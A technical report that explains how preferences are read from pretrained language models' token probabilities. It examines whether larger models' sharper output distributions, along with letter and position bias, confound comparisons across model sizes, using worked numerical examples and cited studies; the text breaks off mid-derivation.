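# Sharper output distributions in larger language models as a confound for preference measurement

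## How a preference is read from a pretrained model's probabilities

A pretrained language model, also called a base model, has been trained only to predict text, not yet to act as an assistant. To find out what such a model favours, such as one political answer over another, researchers usually give it a question and look up the probability it assigns to each answer. They may then repeat the measurement on larger models of the same family to see whether the preference grows with size. But a larger model may concentrate its probability more heavily on its top answer to every question, in which case the favoured answer scores higher without any change in what the model favours.

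### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in text as tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

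Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. Setting $T = 1$ leaves the logits unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between them before they are converted to probabilities, and a higher one narrows the gaps. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first token gets 63.7% of the probability at $T = 1$, 86.9% at $T = 0.5$ and 45.3% at $T = 2$. The ranking of the four tokens is the same at all three temperatures.

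To write text, a program either draws the next token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or always takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). Sampling at a temperature close to zero is nearly the same as greedy decoding. *The temperature parameter* (University of New Mexico, 2026) states that temperature "doesn't change what the model knows".

The same formula can be written with a multiplier in place of the divisor, as in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025). This report calls the multiplier $\beta = 1/T$ the scale factor. The notation is useful because "temperature" suggests a setting chosen by the user, but a network also acquires the scale of its logits in training. If one network's logits lie twice as far apart as another's on every question, its probabilities at $T = 1$ equal the other's at $T = 0.5$.

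### The margin and the entropy

Take a question with two answers, A and B, and suppose the logit of A is 0.4 above the logit of B. That gap is the margin. When one probability is divided by the other, the sum over the vocabulary cancels, so at $T = 1$ the odds of A against B depend on nothing but the margin $m$:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{m}, \qquad \text{share of A} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

A margin of 0.4 gives odds of about 1.49 to 1, which is 60% for A. Doubling the margin to 0.8 raises the odds to 2.23 to 1, or 69%. A's score rises by nine points, although A is the preferred option in both cases. A margin of zero means an even split, and a negative margin means B leads.

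Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum for two options is 1. In the example, entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.89 as the margin doubles.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) contains a proof that the entropy of a softmax distribution never decreases as temperature rises. In the proof, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the scale factor $\beta$ is $-\beta$ times the probability-weighted variance of the logits. A variance cannot be negative, so entropy never rises as $\beta$ increases, and it stays constant only when all the logits are equal. A drop in entropy on a single question does not show that the scale factor has risen, however, because entropy can also drop when the model comes to favour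 a particular answer more.

### The usual procedure

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied what they call the standard method to 43 models, including base models and assistants, with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Each prompt gave the question, then the answers labelled with letters, then the word "Answer:". The researchers took the probability of each letter as the next token, discarded the rest of the vocabulary, and renormalised the letters' probabilities so that they summed to one.

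Renormalisation hides how much probability the model originally gave to the answers. A model that gives 6% to A, 4% to B and 90% to tokens that are not answers has the same renormalised split, 60 to 40, as a model that gives 60% to A and 40% to B. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), a study of how models score a depression questionnaire, therefore reports the sum before rescaling, which it calls "option mass". Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, call the same quantity a completeness index. It is especially important for base models, which have not been trained to reply with a letter. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which reads first-token probabilities from Qwen3 base models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, uses the prompt wording that put the most probability on valid answers. That prompt ended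 with "My choice is Letter:".

The measured preference can also depend on how token variants are counted. The letter A with a space before it and the letter A without one are different tokens, and the depression study adds their probabilities. If one answer has two variants at 25% each and another has a single variant at 40%, the first has the higher total, although greedy decoding would produce the second.

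A longer answer tends to have a lower probability simply because it has more tokens. One common correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating models, lists this among several options. The score in *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) also averages over tokens, and the paper cautions that the resulting two-way figure is a relative preference between two fixed candidates, not a calibrated probability over all possible answers. Single-token answers such as "yes" and "no" are the simplest case because they need no length correction and the margin is the difference of their two logits.

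A score renormalised over the offered answers can rise because the favoured answer gained probability or because its competitor lost it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation in five families of pretrained models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, they measured how closely each question's score correlated with training compute. For the log-probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 on roughly 90% of the questions, but after renormalisation it was that high on only 40%. The wrong answers' probabilities also changed with scale, in ways that varied from question to question.

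The last step is to average the probabilities over many questions and over the order of the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that every model they tested substantially favored the letter A, whichever answer it labeled, and that this bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. They therefore posed each question with its answers in every possible order, up to a limit of 5,000 orders (50 for OpenAI's models), and averaged the probabilities.

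Averaging the probabilities from the two answer orders does not fully remove the bias towards a letter, because it pulls the result towards 50%. Suppose the favoured answer leads by 0.4 in log-odds on its content, and the letter A adds 2.0 to whichever answer carries it. The margin is 2.4 in one order, which gives 92%, and −1.6 in the other, which gives 17%. The mean of the two probabilities is 54%. The mean of the two margins is 0.4, which corresponds to the correct figure of 60%. Averaging margins removes an additive bias completely, but real biases need not be additive. *Emulate or Estimate?* found signs of position bias in its 14-billion-parameter base model and dropped the first-token reading for its main evaluation.

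### Three scores

Each of the $N$ test items has a margin $m_i$, which is positive when the option of interest is ahead. There are three obvious ways to combine these margins into one number.

| Score | Formula | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{1+e^{-m_i}}$ | How often would the option appear if answers were sampled? |
| Win share | share of items with $m_i > 0$ | On how many items is the option ahead? |
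| Mean margin | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i$ | By how much is it ahead, in log-odds? |

These measures can disagree widely, even about which option the model prefers, without any of them being wrong. For example, if an option has margins of 0.4, 0.4 and −2.0 on three items, it wins two of the three, so its win share is 67%, but its average probability is 44% and its mean margin is −0.4.

Average probability is the natural choice for studying behaviour because it predicts how often the model will give an answer when sampled at the temperature used for the measurement. This prediction applies only when the model gives one of the offered answers, so it is less useful when the option mass is low. Under greedy decoding, the win share is a better predictor.

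Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, use a measure similar to the win share. They trained base models further on mixtures of opinions from two demographic groups, counted the questions on which a model's top answer matched one group's majority answer, and divided by the number on which it matched either group's. The main patterns held when they recomputed agreement from the full answer distributions, which is some evidence that their result did not depend on the choice of score.

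In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) argues for using margins. He rescales the probabilities of "A" and "B" to sum to one and takes the log-odds, because contributions add up on this scale and probabilities bunch together near zero and one. Raising a margin from 0 to 1 takes the probability from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 5 takes it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. However, a single lopsided item can dominate the mean margin, as the −2.0 did above.

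### What "preference" means for a text predictor

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) treats a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, setting aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. The paper studied finished assistants that had to carry out the tasks they picked. A base model only continues a document, so saying that it prefers A to B means that, across some set of prompts, it gives A more probability than B as the next piece of text.

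A 60% probability on the letter A describes the model's completions and doesn't establish that it wants anything. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The paper argues that almost all the theories of belief and desire it considers suggest that language agents have both. Even if that is right about agents, putting 60% on the letter A is not an attempt to bring anything about. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) is stricter and argues that it is inappropriate to ascribe preferences even to a dialogue agent, although a character the agent plays can appear to have them. On that view, the base model has no authentic voice underneath the characters, so it makes little sense to look for the model's own opinion behind its completions.

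A measured preference therefore depends on both the model and the set of prompts. Mohammadi asked instruction-tuned models (models with further training to answer users) to choose between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised one model's probability for the cheaper flight from 43.8% to 53.1%. Adding five blank lines lowered another's from 91.5% to 59.3%. The margins changed by about 0.4 and 2.0, so invisible text can shift a margin by as much as the entire preference in the example of A and B.

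Buchanan and Foster set out a formal economic interpretation of choice probabilities. In their model, each option has a fixed utility, random noise is added to it, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are given by the softmax formula, with logits as utilities and temperature as the size of the noise. As the noise approaches zero, the probabilities show only how the options rank. When they had twelve models choose among investments, the rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of preference could change when an option moved to another position or when a plainly worse third option was added. Their framework also needs a conversion rate from utility to logits. They hold this rate constant across prompts, but the framework doesn't require different models to share it.

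### Why size complicates the reading

Suppose a small model gives the option of interest 60% on average and a large one gives it 69%. The difference could come from sharpening, which is a rise in the scale factor that multiplies every margin equally and so preserves their signs and relative sizes. It could also come from a shift, which is a change in the margins that no single scale factor can produce, such as a new lean towards one kind of answer. If both occurred, the average probability doesn't show how much each contributed. The same ambiguity affects current work on assistants. Wang and colleagues define the strength of a model's preferences as the mean distance of its fitted win probabilities from an even split, and they report that strength increases with capability across 20 models. More capable models may well care more, in the behavioural sense, about which task they get, but larger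 scale factors alone would also raise the score.

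## Do larger pretrained models give sharper distributions?

If large and small base models had the same scale factor, comparing their preferences would be much simpler. Whether they do must be measured, but the way base models learn gives a reason to expect larger ones to have sharper output distributions, at least on average.

### Why training should lower entropy

Training adjusts a base model to lower its log loss, also called cross-entropy. At each position in a text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average over a large body of text measures how badly the model predicts what people write. Larger models generally reach a lower loss.

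Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a property that links this loss to sharpness. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim \hat p}\,[-\log \hat p(\hat Y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\,[-\log \hat p(Y)]$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model and $p^*$ is the distribution of human text. Both sides average the same quantity. The left side averages it over text the model writes, which gives the model's entropy, and the right side averages it over text people write, which gives the log loss. A model whose entropy is above its loss is underconfident and tends to write incoherent text, while one whose entropy is below its loss is overconfident and tends to repeat itself. If two models are both calibrated, the one with the lower loss must also have the lower entropy.

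For single tokens, training itself pushes a model towards calibration. Multiply all the logits $z_j$ by a scale factor $\beta$, and let $y$ be the token that actually came next. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\beta z_y + \log \sum_j e^{\beta z_j}\Big]$$

Its derivative at $\beta = 1$ is the average of $\sum_j p_j z_j - z_y$. Since $\log p_j$ is $z_j$ minus a constant shared by the whole vocabulary, the derivative equals the log loss minus the entropy. A small change in $\beta$ therefore lowers the loss whenever the two differ, with an increase needed if entropy is above the loss and a decrease if it is below. So if no rescaling of the logits can lower a model's loss, the model is calibrated for single tokens, whatever its size.

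This argument predicts lower entropy in larger models, but it doesn't predict sharpening in the sense of multiplying every margin by a common factor. Take a set of two-way questions with right answers. A model with no information about the answers gives each option 50%, so its entropy and its loss are both 1 bit. A better model gives 90% to one option and is right 90% of the time, so its entropy and its loss are both 0.47 bits. The better model is much sharper, but its margins are about 2.2 in one direction or the other, while the first model's are all zero. Scaling can't produce that difference, because zero times any factor is still zero. The better model's margins are shifted by what it learned about the answers.

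Doubling the second model's margins without giving it new information raises the probability of its favoured option to 98.8% and lowers its entropy to 0.10 bits. The model is still right only 90% of the time, so its loss rises from 0.47 to 0.65 bits. Further training would tend to undo the change.

The prediction is also about an average over all text, and it can fail for particular questions. Suppose 60% of the documents that contain a question continue with answer A and 40% with answer B. A perfect predictor would give A a probability of 60%. A small model that starts by giving A 50% should become sharper as it improves, while one that starts at 95% should become flatter. On matters of opinion, lower loss could therefore go with either higher or lower entropy.

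### Entropy in ordinary text and code

Cao and colleagues measured how miscalibrated real models are. They used base models from the Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion) families. Each model continued a text from its first 128 tokens. The texts were Wikipedia passages, stories from an online writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. For stories and solutions, the model also received the story prompt or the programming problem. They used 5,000 examples for each model on each dataset and stopped the samples at 1,024 tokens. They calculated calibration error as the average entropy per generated token minus the average log loss on the human continuation.

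Entropy was well above the loss at every model size. It started close to the loss and then rose as the model generated more text, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. During training the model predicts from human text, but during generation it predicts from its own output, so one odd token makes the next one harder to predict.

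Cao and colleagues fitted a power law, in which this error is proportional to model size raised to some exponent. An exponent of zero means that size makes no difference, and a negative exponent means that the error shrinks as models get larger.

| Model families | Wikipedia and stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Pythia | about 0.0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

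The largest Qwen2.5 model is 144 times the size of the smallest. Over that range, an exponent of −0.13 would cut the error roughly in half, and an exponent of −0.35 would cut it to less than a fifth.

They offer a simplified theory of why text and code differ, in which a model goes off course when it generates a token that it saw only once in training. How often that happens depends on how common rare tokens are. If the frequency of the token at rank $i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing a once-seen token changes with the number of training examples $m$ as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. The value of $\alpha$ was close to 1 in the two text datasets, which gives an exponent near zero, and 1.5 in the code dataset, which gives −0.33. The fit is encouraging, but it rests on only three datasets, and the training data are secret for every model family except Pythia, so the exponents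 could reflect differences in data as well as size.

Exponents near zero imply that larger base models are sharper on average when they continue ordinary text. The calibration error is entropy minus loss, so if the error stays the same while the loss falls, entropy must fall by the same amount. Where the error shrinks as well, as it does for code, entropy falls by more than the loss. The larger models are not overconfident, though, since their entropy is still above their loss.

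The upward drift in entropy matters little for most preference measurements. A first-token reading comes directly after a human-written prompt, before the model has generated any text that could cause drift. Scoring fixed answers also avoids the problem, since the model doesn't generate them. The drift does matter in studies that classify long answers written by the model.

Cao and colleagues also found that roughly the same sampling temperature removed the calibration error at every size within a family. If larger models had logits on too large a scale for how well they predict, they would need a higher temperature than smaller ones. Instruction tuning lowered entropy but raised the log loss, and it left the largest models with entropy below their loss, so one can infer little about a base model from how sharp the assistant built on it is.

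### Better ranking or larger margins?

The fall in entropy could come from better predictions or from a larger scale factor. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) helps to tell these apart by splitting log loss into three parts, one of which depends only on how the model ranks the tokens, while the other two depend on the probabilities.

The calculation starts by finding, at every position in a text, how many tokens the model scored above the correct one. This number is the rank-based error $e$. If the correct token came first, $e$ is 0, and if four others beat it, $e$ is 4. All positions with the same error then form a group. Let $p_e$ be the share of positions in group $e$, and let $Q_e$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the correct tokens in that group received. The log loss is the average of $-\log p$ over all positions, which is the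 same as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_e p_e \log Q_e$$

The values $Q_e$ need not add up to one, so Yan and colleagues divide them by their sum $C$ to get a distribution $q_e = Q_e / C$. Substituting $Q_e = C q_e$ and rearranging gives three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = H + D - \log C$$

Here $H = \sum_e p_e \log (1/p_e)$ is the error-entropy, $D = \sum_e p_e (\log p_e - \log q_e)$ is the self-alignment, and $\log C$ is the confidence.

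Error-entropy is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, which in a trained model is the top one. Self-alignment is zero when the probabilities at each rank are proportional to how often the correct token has that rank. Confidence is high when correct tokens receive a lot of probability given their rank.

A common scale factor cannot change error-entropy, because it never changes a ranking. Imagine a model that gives its four candidate tokens 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% at every position, with the correct token first 70% of the time and second 30% of the time. Doubling all the margins changes the four probabilities to about 86%, 10%, 2% and 2%. The loss then breaks down as follows, in bits:

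| Term | Original margins | Doubled margins |
|---|---|---|
| Error-entropy | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Self-alignment | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Minus confidence | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Log loss | 1.21 | 1.17 |

If larger models differed from smaller ones only in scale, error-entropy would be the same at every size and the other two terms would change.

Yan and colleagues found almost the reverse. They ran 32 pretrained models, from 14 million to 72 billion parameters, on text from Wikipedia, on C4 (a collection of web pages) and on code from GitHub. For each term they fitted a power law in model size and reported $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the fit accounts for. With all the models pooled, $R^2$ for error-entropy was 0.86 on Wikipedia, 0.90 on C4 and 0.72 on GitHub, slightly higher than for the log loss itself. For self-alignment, $R^2$ was between 0.22 and 0.36.

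The paper's results table gives a pooled $R^2$ for confidence of between 0.02 and 0.05. Its text gives different figures, between 0.06 and 0.21, but these are also low. Adding a Llama model with 405 billion parameters gave a similar result. Model size therefore predicts a good deal about how well a model ranks tokens but very little about its confidence.

The pooled figures may hide trends within families, however, because families differ in their vocabularies and training data, both of which affect probabilities. Trends within families matter here because most preference studies compare sizes within one family. In the Pythia models, $R^2$ for confidence was 0.81 on Wikipedia, 0.84 on C4 and 0.70 on GitHub. In GPT-2 it ranged from 0.12 on GitHub to 0.94 on C4, and in Qwen it was never above 0.48. Each family has only a handful of models, so a high value can arise by luck, and $R^2$ doesn't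 show whether confidence rises or falls. Still, it is quite possible that confidence changes with size within Pythia.

Self-alignment tended to rise with model size, but this isn't good evidence of sharpening. Doubling the margins raised self-alignment in the example above, but so would any other mismatch between the probabilities and the ranks, including probabilities that are too flat. Yan and colleagues also report that error-entropy makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones, so the other two terms make up a larger share in large models.

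Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured ranking more directly. For a chosen number $k$, they counted how often the correct token was among the model's $k$ most probable tokens. Call this share $R_k$. In 24 models from the Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen families, on four datasets, it followed

$$-\log R_k \propto S^{-\alpha}$$

where $S$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The fit was very close for $k$ from 1 to 100, with $R^2$ of at least 0.97. It broke down when $k$ was 20,000 or 30,000, which is a large part of the vocabulary in most of these models. For $k = 1$ the exponent was a little under 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, a model that ranks the correct token first 30% of the time would do so 38% of the time if it were ten times larger.

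The two papers agree that larger models rank correct tokens higher, though the papers share several authors and so aren't fully independent. Small gains in ranking can produce large changes in behaviour. Yue and colleagues point out that, if tokens are treated as independent, a model ranks $N$ correct tokens first in a row with probability $R_1^N$. Raising $R_1$ from 80% to 90% therefore raises the chance of getting ten in a row from 11% to 35%. Under greedy decoding, this means a long correct answer can appear quite suddenly as models grow, without any change in the scale factor.

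Much of larger models' improvement on ordinary text comes from better ranking, which a scale factor cannot produce. A lower average entropy is therefore weak evidence of a larger scale factor, though larger models may have one too.

### Questions with a right answer

Multiple-choice tests of knowledge are closer in form to preference questions. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, in 14 subject areas. In both Phi-4 and Qwen, near-zero entropy was much more common for correct answers than for wrong ones.

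They then used ROC AUC to measure how well entropy predicts errors. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.70 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.77 for one with 72 billion. In mathematics it rose from 0.63 to 0.73, but in psychology it was 0.77 for both models.

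Larger models could be sharper on such tests because they get more questions right, and entropy is lower on those questions. Suppose that at every size a model's entropy is 0.3 bits on questions it gets right and 1.5 bits on those it gets wrong. A small model that gets 30% right has an average entropy of 1.14 bits, and a large one that gets 60% right has an average of 0.78 bits. The large model looks sharper overall, but only because it gets more questions right. Anyone who used these averages to estimate a scale factor for correcting preference scores would be correcting for that difference in knowledge.

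Sychev and colleagues do not report average entropy by size, so they do not show directly that the larger Qwen model was sharper. Two sizes would also be too few to establish a trend. They list the Qwen models only by size, without saying whether they are base models, and they describe their Mistral model as instruction-tuned in one place and as a base model in another. The study is therefore better evidence about how entropy relates to correctness than about the effect of size on base models. It also gives a reason not to assume that a larger model's confidence is more reliable. When the researchers compared accuracy with confidence calculated from entropy, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was better calibrated than the 72-billion-parameter one.

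### Survey questions

A preference question has no correct token, so error-entropy is undefined, and training does not push every model towards the same answer. The census study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues is the most direct test of sharpness on such questions. Its base models came from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, MPT, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3 families. The researchers measured entropy on a scale where 1 means all answers are equally likely, so they could compare questions with different numbers of options.

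With the answers in their original order, entropy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, so smaller models gave sharper distributions. The content of the question made little difference. Any one model had similar entropy on the census questions about sex and about giving birth in the past 12 months, even though Americans divide almost evenly on the first and most answer "No" to the second.

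The small models' distributions were sharp because the models strongly favoured the letter A, which gives low entropy whatever answer A stands for. As this bias weakened with size, the distribution flattened. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that small models favour A because it often begins English sentences, so they relabelled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often. The small models then favoured "I". When the researchers used letters such as R, S and N, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but models of every size became more sensitive to the position of the answers.

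The rise in entropy disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over the possible answer orders. Base models of every size then had an entropy close to 1 on every question. The researchers concluded that the earlier differences between models came mostly from biases towards particular answer letters and positions. They got very similar results with about 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys and about 2,300 from international ones, so the pattern is not limited to census questions.

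Models with an entropy near 1 after averaging may still lean towards one answer, because averaging probabilities pulls a letter-biased model towards an even split. Suppose a small model and a large model both favour one answer by a margin of 0.4, and labelling an answer A adds 4 to its margin in the small model and 1 in the large one.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured answer labelled A | 98.8% | 80.2% |
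| Favoured answer labelled B | 2.7% | 35.4% |
| Average probability | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| Entropy of the average | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Mean margin | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both averages look nearly uniform, although both models have a real lean. The average probability also rises by seven points from the small model to the large one, even though neither the lean nor its scale has changed. A weaker letter bias can therefore make a preference appear to grow, just as sharpening can.

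The evidence that answers were close to uniform is better for the larger models. Even with the answer options in a fixed order, the entropy of these models' answers often matched that of a uniform distribution. Averaging over orders cannot explain this, and a bias toward particular letters would usually lower the entropy. The small models are harder to judge because letter bias could be hiding any preference they have.

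The near-uniform answers also affect studies of whose opinions a model reflects. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models were most aligned with people who have lower incomes, are politically moderate, or are Protestant or Roman Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups give the most uniform survey answers within the categories of income, ideology and religion. A near-uniform distribution is closer to the answers of an evenly divided group than to those of a group with a clear majority view, so the apparent agreement need not come from shared opinions. Randomising the answer order also removed most of the differences between models in how well they matched the groups.

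These results date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest base models in the study are from the Llama 3 family. Later models were trained on more text and may handle lettered questions better. However, *Emulate or Estimate?* reports signs of position bias, which suggests that such effects have not gone away entirely. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the margin by which a base model's own answer leads its rival grows little with size.

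### A contrast from assistants

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, compared models of different sizes on choices that are clearly matters of preference, such as where to travel. All nine models are instruction-tuned, so the results do not directly apply to base models. The researchers gave each model 300 American airports and asked it 20 times to write down how likely it would be to choose each one as a destination, rather than reading the probabilities from the logits.

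Among the Llama models, the top destination had a probability of 9.0% with 8 billion parameters, 17.1% with 70 billion and 17.4% with 405 billion. The increase from 8 to 70 billion looks like sharpening, but the top destination often changed too, whereas a single scale factor would have kept the destinations in the same order. Given the same description of a traveller, the two larger models agreed on the top destination only 30% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with them even less.

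Some of the small model's spread may also come from inconsistency. In their first answers, the small model listed 29 destinations and the largest model listed 30. Over 20 answers, the small model listed 100 different destinations, the largest listed 54, and the 70-billion-parameter model listed 32. Pooling answers that disagree produces a flat distribution even if each answer is fairly concentrated. The 70-billion-parameter model also belongs to a later release (Llama 3.3) than the other two (Llama 3.1), so the models differ in more than size.

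How sharp a model looks can depend even more on how the question is asked. In a pilot test, Huang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter model 300 times to name a single destination from Indianapolis. At a temperature of 1, it named Chicago's O'Hare airport 97% of the time and Chicago's Midway 3% of the time. When it instead wrote down probabilities at the same temperature, it spread them over 34 airports. The entropy was 0.18 bits by the first method and 4.25 bits by the second. Comparing a small model measured one way with a large model measured the other way would therefore not show how size affects sharpness.

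### How the answer depends on the kind of question

For base models, the effect of size on entropy differs in direction from one kind of question to another.

| Kind of question | Entropy in larger base models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing ordinary text or code | Lower | Better prediction, including better ranking of tokens |
| Knowledge tests | Probably lower, but not measured directly here | More questions answered correctly |
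| Lettered survey questions in a fixed order | Higher | Weaker pull of the letter A |
| Survey questions averaged over answer orders | About the same, close to the maximum | Weak leans, and averaging that hides letter bias |

The evidence for lower entropy is strongest where there is a correct answer to predict, and even there much of the change is a shift in the margins. On survey questions, the sharpening that would make a larger model's preferences look stronger is absent or reversed. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every larger base model is sharper and discount its preferences accordingly. On lettered questions in a fixed order, the small model's probabilities may be too concentrated instead, and in that case a scale factor estimated from Wikipedia text would adjust the comparison in the wrong direction.

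## How sharpening alone changes a preference score

If a larger model's margins differ from a smaller model's only by a larger scale factor, both models favour the same answer on every item. The larger model's preference score can still be higher, lower or the same, depending on which score the researcher uses and how large the smaller model's margins are.

### The effect on a single item

If the option of interest has a margin $m$, a scale factor $\beta$ gives it the probability

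$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}$$

The slope of this curve is the rate at which the probability changes as the scale factor grows:

$$\frac{dp}{d\beta} = m\,p\,(1-p)$$

The slope has the same sign as the margin, so sharpening raises the probability of an option that is ahead and lowers the probability of one that is behind. Probabilities change most for items with moderate margins. Near a tie, $m$ is close to zero, so multiplying it makes little difference. When one option already has almost all the probability, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and sharpening can add little more. At $\beta = 1$, the slope is steepest at a margin of about 1.54, where the option has 82% of the probability.

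| Margin | Probability | Probability after doubling the margin | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 10.9 |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 2.0 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10.1 |
| 4.0 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 1.8 |

Doubling a margin adds at most about 15 points to an item's score. Because the gain depends on the starting margin, doubling can make one preference seem to grow much faster than another. If a model's margins are near 1 on questions about taxes and near 4 on questions about cruelty to animals, doubling them all adds 15 points to the first score and less than 2 to the second. A researcher might conclude that larger models become more opinionated about taxes in particular, although both sets of margins grew by the same factor.

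### Two larger models with nearly the same score

In a hypothetical example, a small model and two larger models are tested on the same five items. Large model A's margin on each item is twice the small model's, which is pure sharpening. Large model B's margin on each item is the small model's plus 0.4, which is a shift.

| | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 | 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 | 1.4, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 |
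| Probabilities | 73%, 65%, 60%, 55%, 45% | 88%, 77%, 69%, 60%, 40% | 80%, 73%, 69%, 65%, 55% |
| Average probability | 59.5% | 66.8% | 68.4% |
| Win share | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Mean margin | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Model A gives the same probabilities as the small model would at a temperature of 0.5. No change of temperature could make the small model match model B's probabilities, because the fifth margin has the opposite sign in model B.

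The mean margin is the same in A and B, and the average probability differs by only 1.6 points. If a researcher estimated the average probabilities by sampling one answer to each of 1,000 items like these, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so chance could easily hide the gap. With a shift of 0.325 instead of 0.4, both models would have the same average probability, 66.8%. The win share differs between A and B, but only because the fifth item was close enough to a tie for the shift to flip it.

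Counting only clear preferences does not help either, because sharpening pushes items over a fixed threshold just as a shift does. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that a model's choice is a distribution over the alternatives, so a researcher needs a threshold for how much of it must favour one alternative before attributing a preference. With a threshold of two-thirds, the small model clearly prefers the option on one item, while A and B each clearly prefer it on three.

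### When sharpening lowers the score

As $\beta$ grows, the probability on each item approaches 100% if the option is ahead and 0% if it is behind. The average probability therefore approaches the win share, counting an exact tie as half a win. In the five-item example, the average rises from 59.5% at $\beta = 1$ to 76.5% at $\beta = 5$ and 79.6% at $\beta = 10$, approaching the win share of 80%.

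When $\beta$ is close to zero, the average probability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta \bar m}{4}$$

where $\bar m$ is the mean margin at $\beta = 1$. So as the scale factor rises from zero, the average probability leaves 50% in the direction of the mean margin but ends at the win share. If the option has a positive mean margin and a win share below 50%, the average must eventually turn round. Three items with margins of 3, −0.5 and −0.5 are enough to show this:

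| Scale factor | Average probability | Win share | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 51% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 41% | 33% | 2.67 |

At a scale factor of $\beta = 1$, the option has 95% of the probability on the first item, so it can gain at most 5 points there. It has 38% on each of the other two items, and by $\beta = 4$ it loses 26 points on each. Its average across the three items drops below 50% at about $\beta = 2.2$.

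If three models of increasing size had these scale factors, a reader would conclude from the mean margin that the preference grew, from the average probability that it faded and then reversed, and from the win share that it didn't change. The three measures can disagree in this way whenever a model favours an option strongly on a few items and leans slightly against it on most of the others.

### More than two options

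With several options, sharpening does not always help an option that is ahead of most of its rivals. If option $i$ has the logit $z_i$ at $\beta = 1$, then

$$\frac{dp_i}{d\beta} = p_i\Big(z_i - \sum_j p_j z_j\Big)$$

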